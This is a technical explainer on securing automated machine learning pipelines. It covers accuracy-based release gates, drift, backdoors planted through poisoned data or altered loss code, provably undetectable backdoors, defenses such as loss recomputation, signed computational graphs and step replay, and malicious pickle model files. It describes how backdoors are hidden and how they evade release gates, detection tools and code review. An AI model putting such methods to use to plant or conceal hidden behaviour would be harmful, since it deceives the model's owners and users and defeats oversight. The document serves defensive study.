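# Detecting malicious code and gradual behaviour change in automated machine learning pipelines

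## How automated training pipelines check a model, and what an accuracy score leaves out

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Organisations that rely on such models usually run a pipeline, an automated series of steps that collects data, trains a model, tests it, releases it and later retrains it on newer data. The practice of building and running pipelines is called MLOps (machine learning operations), and most of its methods come from the automated testing and release of ordinary software. The release gate, near the end of the pipeline, is the automatic check that determines whether a newly trained model goes into use. It is usually based on a score such as accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right.

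In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) studied 3,000 pipelines at Google that produced more than 450,000 models over four months. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and about 1% of pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. Only one retraining in four led to a release. A model might not be released because it did no better than its predecessor, because it failed a check, or because the release mechanism limits how often it swaps models. The figures are five years old and come from one company, but at a similar rate nobody reviews each model individually.

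This kind of gate catches a model that has become clearly worse. It is much worse at catching a model with a hidden behaviour, a file that runs malicious code when opened, or a series of models that gradually drift from what their owners wanted. Following one model through the pipeline shows why.

### One retraining cycle

One example is the small pipeline in Shankar and Parameswaran's *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021). It uses New York taxi records, with 17 attributes per ride, to predict whether a rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, describes the steps that such a pipeline repeats.

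The cycle begins when new records arrive in batches, often one per day. Each training run reads a rolling window of the latest batches. The pipeline logs each batch's attributes, their types and some summary statistics. Xin and colleagues found that consecutive models in the Google pipelines were trained on data that overlapped heavily but still differed a good deal in distribution.

The next data checks are rule-based, which means they are fixed tests that someone writes in advance, such as a value range, a file format or a minimum score. Google Cloud's guide says the pipeline should stop so that people can investigate if the data break the expected format, for example because the fare column is missing or holds impossible values. If the format is fine but the statistical properties of the values have changed significantly, the guide treats the change as a new pattern in the world and a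 reason to retrain. That is sensible when the data are genuine, but if someone has tampered with them, detecting the change leads straight to training on the tampered records.

Rules like these catch gross errors, such as a negative distance. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that a pipeline's performance can still decline over time without breaking any of them, and that the usual statistical alternative raises too many alarms. Testing each attribute separately can yield thousands of results, and on a large dataset even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so engineers tire of the alarms.

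The pipeline then builds features, the values that the model takes as input, such as the hour of the day from a pick-up time. An optional feature store keeps the definitions in one place so that the live service computes features the same way as training did. Ordinary software tests check the feature code. The training checks are equally basic. They test whether the loss, a measure of the model's error on its training examples, goes down, whether any undefined numbers appear, and whether each component produces the files it should.

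Evaluation runs the trained model on a holdout set of examples kept out of training and computes accuracy and perhaps other scores. Google Cloud advises teams to compute these scores for separate segments of the data too, because a model can improve overall while its accuracy varies widely between regions. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, describes the same weakness in live systems, where failures often occur in a small part of the input range and overall scores do not show them.

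The scores determine whether a new model passes the release gate. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes this gate in TFX, the family of tools that the Google pipelines used. The Evaluator scores the new model and a baseline model on the same evaluation data. If the new model meets the developer's criteria, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed" and another component deploys it. The sample settings require at least 50% accuracy and allow no drop beyond a rounding error from the most recently blessed model. MLflow, another widely used tool, also lets developers set a fixed threshold and a minimum change against a baseline. Many teams then send the new model a small share of live traffic before it takes over the rest.

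The live service fetches its models from a model registry. A metadata store alongside the registry records each run's code versions, times and scores, who or what started the run, and where to find the previous model in case engineers need to restore it. Unless someone signs these log entries, they are weak evidence of where a file came from.

Monitoring is harder than testing because in live use the right answers come late or not at all. For a model that predicts tips, a power cut in one part of the city can delay the meter data that would show what riders tipped. Until the answers arrive, Shankar and Parameswaran suggest estimating live accuracy by weighting the model's training accuracy in each area by the number of live rides there. Suppose the model was correct for 80% of Financial District rides and 50% of Midtown rides in training, and live traffic so far consists of 100 Financial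 District rides and 500 Midtown rides. The estimated live accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600, or 55%. This estimate changes with the mix of rides, but not when Midtown riders start to tip differently, because the calculation still uses the 50% from training.

Finally, the pipeline retrains the model on a schedule, when new data arrives, when performance drops, when the inputs change markedly, or when an engineer sees a reason to retrain.

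### Hostile code, poisoned training and drift

A software package, training script or model file can contain instructions that attack the machine that runs them, for instance to steal passwords. The resulting model may still be excellent, so its accuracy score does not reveal the attack, and the harm may already have happened by the time the pipeline computes the score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems out of its classification of machine learning attacks and assigns them to traditional cybersecurity. Model files are hard to place in this division because data scientists treat them as sets of learned numbers, but they may also contain programs that run when a computer opens them.

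Other attacks change what the model learns. Poisoning alters the training data, or the source the pipeline collects it from, so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker who controls the training code can cause the same misbehaviour without altering the data. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and NIST notes that standard performance scores usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to detect. It is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, which can be any feature of the input, such as a phrase or a pattern of pixels.

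In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of a backdoored model, using image classifiers. An attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The model still learns the ordinary task from the unaltered images, but it also learns to assign the attacker's class to images with the patch. In one demonstration, a street-sign classifier identified stop signs correctly unless they carried a special sticker, which made it classify them as speed-limit signs. Such a network performs as well on the user's own training and validation samples as the best networks without a backdoor. A customer who outsources training and tests the model on held-out images before accepting it therefore sees high accuracy despite the backdoor.

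Behavioural drift is a change in what successive versions of a model do, whether or not their scores change. It is not always anyone's fault, and it often starts with a change in the outside world. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives. For example, far more taxi rides than usual start near Times Square on New Year's Eve, but the kind of ride that earns a good tip stays the same. Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer for a given input. In a recession, the same ride at the same hour on the same route brings a smaller tip. A pipeline that retrains on data that has drifted in either way will produce a model that behaves differently, which is usually what its owners want.

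Sometimes the change comes from a supplier. Many companies rent access to a language model and build on it, and the supplier can replace the model with a new version without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller change. A database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test, but a new one written the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure may be the cause. That is possible, but one changed result is weak evidence, because a model's answers can vary even when its version stays the same. In a 2024 study also summarised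 in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated questions to the same versions of two OpenAI models. One gave a different answer 2.8% of the time and the other 7.0%.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, gives a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift. Gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. This is a reasonable first guess, but one of the document's own examples of drift, a data source switching from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. An attacker can also make changes gradually, or plant a backdoor that causes no visible change.

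Leest and colleagues describe a case in which statistics alone cannot identify the cause of an alarm. A website's records show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users, which triggers an alarm in the model that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic for a week, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what young users do, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have altered a data format upstream and corrupted the records, in which case retraining would make things worse. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check the campaign calendar and the error logs.

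### What an accuracy score cannot show

*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) notes that researchers have long relied on accuracy and loss to choose between models, and that these metrics may not capture how well a whole system does its job. It is easy to calculate what they miss for backdoors and drift.

Take a test set of 10,000 examples, and a backdoor whose trigger turns up by chance in one input out of 100,000. The probability that the test set contains at least one triggered input is

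1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

In nine tests out of ten, the evaluation never triggers the backdoor. In the remaining one, it most likely records a single extra error, which changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Sampling error is thirty times as large, since a model that is 90% accurate has a standard error of 0.3 points on a test set of 10,000 examples. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, a team would need about 300,000 labelled examples, and it would then have to notice one wrong answer among them.

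This is the easy version of the problem because the trigger occurs in nature. An attacker can instead choose an artificial trigger, such as a particular sticker or a nonsense string of characters, that ordinary data never contain. Using a larger test set drawn from ordinary data does not help detect such a trigger.

An accuracy score also leaves out which examples a model gets right. Suppose two models each get 9,000 of the 10,000 test examples right. They agree on every example if they make the same mistakes, but if their mistakes fall on entirely different examples, they disagree on 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 of them, or 20%. The gate receives two identical scores in both cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the disagreement between two models is at most the sum of their error rates, and that accuracy does not determine the disagreement below that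 limit.

An improvement in the score can also hide such a change. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, calculate that when a model with 90% accuracy is replaced by one with 91%, the two may differ on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. They call the share of predictions that change "predictive churn", and give the example of a lender that adopts a more accurate model and then refuses people it would have approved using the old one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examines companies' moves from one version of a commercial language model to the next, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines successive revisions of the instructions given to a language model. Both count the answers that become right separately from those that become wrong, because the two can offset each other and leave the overall score almost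 unchanged.

The direct remedy is to measure the disagreement. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for behavioural drift between a version t and its successor:

D(t, t+1) = the share of requests on which version t and version t+1 choose a different outcome,

where an outcome might be to answer, to decline, to pass the request to a person or to authorise an action. Nobody has to know the right answer in order to compute it, which makes it cheap. A value above zero is no failure in itself, since the update may have corrected mistakes, but it tells the engineers which requests to read. *RADE* is frank about what the number cannot detect. If both versions answer, and the new answer is worse, D stays at zero. A backdoor escapes it too, for the reason already given: the sample of requests would have to contain the trigger.

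A gate can also miss a slow decline if it compares each new model only with the previous release. Suppose it allows a loss of up to 0.5 points of accuracy, and twenty releases in a row each lose 0.4 points. Every release passes, and accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. At the average rates in the Google study, with seven retrainings a day and one in four released, this would take less than twelve days. A gate that compares each candidate with the original model's 90% would block the second release, which is 0.8 points lower. An absolute minimum also helps if someone sets it carefully, but the 50% in TensorFlow's sample settings would let this decline continue for a hundred releases.

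That sample allows practically no loss between one release and the next. Because scores are noisy, a new model that is exactly as good as the old one will score lower about half the time, and a team whose sound models keep failing has good reason to loosen the tolerance. Fixing the baseline also has drawbacks. If the team fixes the score, concept drift may eventually make it unreachable for any sound model. If the team instead keeps the original model and runs it on current data beside each candidate, the standard falls as the original goes stale. Someone therefore has to renew the baseline from time to time, and this should be a deliberate decision rather than a side effect of the last release. The disagreement statistic needs the same care with its baseline, because versions that each differ from their predecessor on 1% of requests can differ from the original on 20% after twenty releases.

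*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a gate that checks more than a new model's accuracy. Its users write conditions on three quantities: the accuracy of the new model, the accuracy of the old one, and the share of predictions that differ between them. A team can require, for example, that a new model change fewer than 10% of the old model's predictions. The system also calculates how many labelled examples a condition needs. Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, requires more than 46,000 labels under the simple formula. Testing 32 models in succession requires 63,000, or 156,000 if the developers learn each result before they build the next model. The higher figure accounts for leakage, because each pass or fail result reveals something about the test set. Developers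 can adjust to it, even unintentionally, and the set gradually becomes less able to distinguish a better model from one that scores well by chance. Renggli and colleagues found shortcuts that reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100 for common conditions, and their system alerts users when a test set is no longer reliable. They state that it cannot detect drift in the incoming data.

### Adversarial checks, and checks at every stage

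Adversarial validation, one of the remedies that go beyond scores and rules, tests whether data have shifted. Despite its name, it does not involve an attacker. An engineer mixes old records with new ones and trains a classifier to tell which are which. If the classifier succeeds, the data have shifted. If it can only guess, it has found no difference. Because the method looks at all the attributes together, it avoids the thousands of separate alarms that come from testing each one individually. It does not show why the data changed, and a few dozen poisoned records among a million would hardly affect the classifier's score.

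Adversarial testing means looking for faults in a pipeline or a model as an attacker would, or planting faults to see whether the checks find them. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs, a practice called mutation testing. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes how researchers adapted it to machine learning. They introduce a fault into the training data or the training program, train a second model, and compare its behaviour with that of the original. One tool, DeepCrime, can introduce 24 kinds of fault, including changes to the training data, the loss function and the validation step. Most of this work evaluates whether a set of test data is good enough to expose a faulty model. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) evaluates the safeguards instead, by planting faults in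 research projects and running the projects' existing checks. This comes closer to what the owner of a pipeline needs to know, because a check that has never failed may be unable to detect a fault, even if the pipeline has one. The method tests only for the faults that somebody thought to plant.

Stage-wise validation means checking data, code, training, evaluation and release separately, instead of running one check at the end. A check at the stage where a change happens may catch problems that testing the model's answers cannot, such as an extra line in the training script or a registry file that differs from the one that passed evaluation. The NSA guidance takes this approach and assigns security tasks to six stages, from planning to operation, with adversarial testing in the fourth. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, map threats and countermeasures to each phase of a pipeline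 and test the scheme on a pedestrian-detection system. They find that protections have to be traded off against system performance, so a team cannot simply add every available check.

More checks also give an insider or an intruder more to tamper with. A check is only as reliable as what it compares against. A trusted reference is a copy of data, code or a score that the party being checked cannot alter. Renggli and colleagues' gate uses a modest version of this idea. One team supplies the test set and another submits the models. In the strictest mode, the system accepts every submission without comment and emails the real result to a mailbox that the developers cannot open.

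## Training code that plants a hidden behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss, so whoever writes the code that computes the loss has a lot of control over what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only that code.

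The attack is called "blind" because the attacker only contributes code, for example to an open-source library, and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker still needs to know the task and roughly what kind of data to expect. During training, the altered code makes the model learn a second, hidden task alongside the intended one. It does not change the data files, the model's architecture or the rest of the training program.

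### The experiments

The largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The hidden task was to answer "hen" whenever an image contained a particular pattern of nine pixels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, from scratch with the ordinary loss code and again with the altered code. Both models classified 65.3% of ordinary test images correctly. On images with the pattern, the ordinary model scored 0% on the hidden task and the altered model scored 99%.

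In another experiment, a language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its hidden task was to call a review positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a director with a reputation for terrible films. Anyone who mentions him in a review triggers the backdoor without knowing it exists, so nobody has to tamper with the input. Accuracy on the intended task went from 91.4% to 91.3%, while accuracy on the hidden task rose from 53% to 98%. The hidden task started as high as 53% because there are only two possible answers, so an ordinary model often gives the attacker's answer anyway.

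| Intended task | Trigger | Intended task, before and after | Hidden task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | one pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | a toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
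| Reading two-digit numbers | pixel pattern | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | one pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | a name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The face-counting model has the lowest score on its hidden task, but it may be the most worrying of the seven. It counts the people in a photograph until the trigger appears, then identifies which of four specific people are present. A company could install such a model as an anonymous visitor counter and end up running face recognition.

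### Why the release gate passes these models

The film-review test set had 5,000 reviews, and only a few mentioned Ed Wood. At 91.4% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 examples is about 0.4 percentage points, four times the drop that the backdoor caused. Average accuracy therefore doesn't reveal this backdoor, or any other with a rare trigger.

A gate as strict as TensorFlow's sample settings would have rejected the ImageNet models that lost 0.2 and 0.4 points, but only by chance, because it also rejects many sound models. The same gate would have passed the number-reading model, which scored slightly higher with the backdoor than without it.

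Comparing a new model with its predecessor no longer helps once the altered code has been in the library for more than one release, because both models then have the backdoor. Checks on the stored data find nothing because the data are clean. A company that trains its own models on its own data also has little reason to search those models for triggers, since most tools for this were designed for models or data from outside sources. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that adapted versions of their attack evaded a representative tool from each of the three main families.

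### Testing the value of the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also looked at the tests in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, three of the most popular code repositories for the machine learning framework PyTorch. The tests checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the array the code returned), not its value. A loss that includes a second task has the right shape, so it would pass these tests. Testing the value is harder, partly because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system.

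Some simple value tests are still possible. An untrained classifier with C classes should spread its guesses about evenly, so its loss should be close to ln C, or 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An open-source tool includes this among its 18 quick checks. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) evaluated the tool by planting faults in working models. On 191 models from families not used in developing the tool, it found 78% of the planted faults, while a monitor that watches training runs for warning signs found 48%. But of 28 real PyTorch bugs, silent or otherwise reproducible, that programmers had reported on Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that such a tool could find.

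The ln C test would probably miss a blind backdoor too. An untrained model performs at chance on both the intended task and the hidden one, so its loss on each is about 6.9, and the average of the two losses is also about 6.9.

A more thorough approach is to recompute the loss independently. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to validate the training of large language models. For one training step, it takes the model's outputs, works out in high precision what the loss ought to be, and compares the result with what the training code reported. It also compares the gradient g, the list of changes that the training code wants to make to the weights, with the gradient g_ref from a separate implementation:

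s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

The check fails if s exceeds four times the measured noise, which is the variation expected from rerunning the same step or using less precise arithmetic. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, steps without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and defective steps that failed were at 4.35 times or more, so the margin on either side of the threshold was narrow.

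The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models in September and October 2026. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued with no error message and a falling loss. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed a check for stable training. In one case, the loading code had transposed some of the model's matrices, swapping their rows and columns. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell steadily, and the stability check did not test the loss's value.

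Recomputing the loss should expose a blind backdoor if the altered code is active during the checked step, because the reported loss would include something that the recomputed loss does not. But Wen and colleagues built their system to find accidental errors, and it runs this check on selected steps before a long training run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that altered code can be highly effective even if it acts only in some iterations, so defending against an attacker would require recomputing the loss throughout training.

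It would also need a trusted reference. None of Plumbline's references comes from the code under test, which is an important part of its design. TrainCheck, another tool, infers its rules from training runs known to be good. According to Gwardys, it caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one iteration. But if those earlier runs used the compromised library, the rules may describe the backdoor as normal.

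### Extra time and memory

Learning a second task takes extra computation. An ordinary training step has one forward pass, which runs the model on a batch of examples, and one backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. The basic form of the attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each batch it affects, for a total of five, and uses more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that an attacker could reduce this overhead considerably, although some remained.

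An engineer will notice the extra time only if they know how long training should take. That depends on the hardware, the batch size and many other settings, and someone training a model for the first time on a new machine has nothing to compare it with. A run can also exhaust its memory without any attack if the batches are too large. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that time and memory can reveal the attack only where there are stable baselines for a variety of configurations, which many popular frameworks lacked.

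Unusual training times are easier to notice in a pipeline that retrains the same model every day on the same machines. If training suddenly takes 20% longer after a library update, the team has good reason to read the update. The cause may well be innocent, since updates often change a program's speed. If the altered code was already there when the team first measured the training time, the baseline already includes the time it adds.

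### Comparing the run with a trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own proposal relies on the same extra computation, but it examines which operations the computer performs instead of how long they take. A computational graph records those operations and how they connect, from the input through each layer of the model to the loss. Adding a second task adds branches to the graph.

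Under their proposal, an expert builds, checks and signs the graph for a model, and the developers publish it with the model's code. At every training iteration, the pipeline checks that the graph behind the actual loss exactly matches the signed one. Counting the loss terms would not be enough, because altered code can compute extra terms internally.

This check would catch the attacks in the table even if nobody knew the trigger or the hidden task. It assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody can tamper with the signed graph. It would not catch poisoned data, since a model performs the same operations on a mislabelled image as on a correctly labelled one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that altered code could escape the check by updating the model without changing the graph, but they knew of no efficient way to do that while keeping the model accurate. They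 built a prototype and showed how the graphs of an ordinary and an altered ResNet18 differ, which demonstrates the idea more than it measures how well the check works.

Exact matching is also awkward for large models. When many processors share the work, each may multiply part of a matrix and then combine its result with the others. The answer is the same as on one processor, but the graph differs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) proposes a more flexible comparison, which starts from the simple, more trustworthy graph and applies rules that rewrite operations into equivalent ones. Any part of the distributed graph that still has no equivalent may be an error. TrainVerify, which *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) summarises, goes further and proves that a plan for distributing the training is mathematically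 equivalent to a specification of the model. These tools look for programming errors, but a defender against blind backdoors also wants to find unexplained extra branches.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Another way to check a training run is to repeat a few steps from a recorded starting point, using the recorded data. These steps are reproducible apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run does not work well, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, because two untampered runs that start from different random weights end up with different weights, and both results are valid.

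*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses this to check long runs with little overhead. Its system records a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each step, along with fingerprints of the data and of the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. It then replays randomly chosen steps and checks that the results match the declared training procedure. With the system, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

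Random replay works well because a backdoor normally takes many steps to learn. If the system replays each step with probability p, and the altered code acts in k steps, the chance of missing all of them is roughly

(1 − p)ᵏ.

The ImageNet run from scratch had about 450,000 steps. If the altered code acted in only 1,000 of them, and the system replayed 1% of steps, the chance of missing it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes the trainer cannot forge the records. In the fast version of the system, that depends on the trainer being unable to imitate or modify a piece of deliberately scrambled software.

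Liu and Sharma want to stop a dishonest trainer from departing from the declared procedure. In a blind backdoor attack, however, the trainer is honest but uses a compromised library. The declared procedure would include the altered loss code, so every replay would match. To catch the backdoor, the team would have to replay the steps with a separately obtained copy of the loss code, or someone would have to read the declared version.

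### The limit on inspecting a finished model

Thoroughly examining the finished model would be much simpler than checking the training code, but it cannot always replace that check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical examination of a model can detect a planted backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. Formally, the dishonest training procedure returns a key and a classifier h̃ whose outputs are +1 and −1. The key turns any input x into a nearby input x′ such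 that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

The first of their two main results concerns a customer who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the kind of code used to prove who sent a message, and the model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. This works for any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, which almost all of cryptography assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original is computationally infeasible. But the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who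 examines the model's internals.

The other result covers a customer who has everything: the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to much narrower classes of model, such as a network with one hidden layer of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The honest procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. The dishonest trainer runs the same procedure on the same data, but draws the random numbers so that they conceal a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems too. A second construction, for a network with a different kind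 of hidden unit, assumes that a different problem is hard.

This theorem applies to a customer who receives a model. It does not show that the training code is hard to check. Someone who controls the source of the random numbers can prevent the second backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. They add that this helps a customer who is only renting computing power, but that a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise is in a harder position. A blind backdoor is easier to find in principle, because the change is visible in the source code. The trusted computational graph would not help with the altered random numbers, since the operations stay the same.

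Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to more realistic models, namely deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish their backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The effect is different, though, because the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. They also point out that the backdoor in the cosine construction, though still undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

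*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the idea to standard image classifiers, including ResNet18. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images in a common test and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An ordinary release gate with a good baseline might well reject a model that has lost 8.5 points, even if no inspector could identify the fault.

These theorems do not cover every backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if the model learned it only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and obtain a recogniser too. The basic blind backdoor is therefore probably recoverable, since its trigger also reaches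 the model through examples and labels. However, the defender still needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and there may be none before an attack is discovered.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that cannot be detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare such removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

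Their method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and calculate

(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. The random number cancels out. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so the result is right more often than not, and repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. At no point does anyone have to find out which inputs P gets wrong.

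The same approach works on a model if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, for example if they lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, queries the model on those two, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The method never uses the model's own answer to the suspicious input, which the attacker may have corrupted. It works however the attacker has altered the model, provided that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can test.

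For n input values, the basic method requires the model's usual error to be about 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept. With the 17 input values in the taxi records, that is a factor of 340. The 2024 paper also gives an improved method for linear functions, and methods for polynomials and for a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs or film reviews have any such structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

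Simpler defences also have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. They also proved that an attacker can build a network that a little further training leaves unchanged, so retraining of this kind may achieve nothing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input do not alter the answer. It would disable a trigger of a few pixels, but not one such as a name in a review or a toy in a photograph. It can also make a model worse, because some small changes should alter the answer, such as a line that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

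*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who judges whether an input is a trigger only once it arrives. The attacker has to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the altered model may differ from the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always succeed if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. This measures how flexible a class of models is, and equals the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rare triggers are the hardest to find with a test set but the easiest to defend against in this setting, because the defender already has the suspicious input and can use the model's behaviour on other inputs to predict what the answer should have been.

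With realistic computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which is general enough to include deliberately scrambled programs. It remains unclear whether one exists for the large networks used in practice.

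### How far code review can be trusted

A team can learn only so much from the finished model, so detection depends heavily on someone reading the training code. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered manual review the only defence that open-source machine learning frameworks had against malicious code. Review can catch a blind backdoor before the first training run, whatever its trigger, and it can also catch a suspicious source of random numbers. But at the time, thousands of modified copies of these frameworks were in circulation, many of them private, and it was unclear who reviewed them.

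AI models now do some of this reading. At Amazon, an AI agent operates Plumbline under human supervision, and reading the code first revealed the transposed matrices that the stability check had missed. Deliberately disguised code is harder to recognise. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), automated code scanners raised no alert about a planted backdoor, and two AI models missed it in all 30 of their audits. A clean AI review is therefore not proof that code is safe, although one backdoor designed to escape notice cannot show how often AI review fails in general.

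Reviewers also have to read the other software that the training framework depends on. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 27 originated in such software, and a careful review of the framework alone would have missed all of them. A review applies only to the version that the reviewer read, so Plumbline also checks that each training job runs the intended version of the framework, with the library versions that the framework specifies.

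## Model files that run hostile code when they are opened

Many pipelines start from a model that somebody else trained. Engineers download it from a public site, most often Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models, and either use it unchanged or train it further on their own data. The training code rarely comes with the model, so engineers usually can't review it. The model file may itself contain a program, depending on its format.

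### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

In a running Python program, a model is a collection of linked objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores the model as a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter carries out the instructions in order.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of these instructions that matter for security. One imports a function or class by name from the Python software on the machine, and the other calls the imported function with arguments that the file supplies. Library authors have good reasons to use both. For example, a class for arrays of weights can name a function that reads the weights from a separate file, and pickle will call that function during loading.

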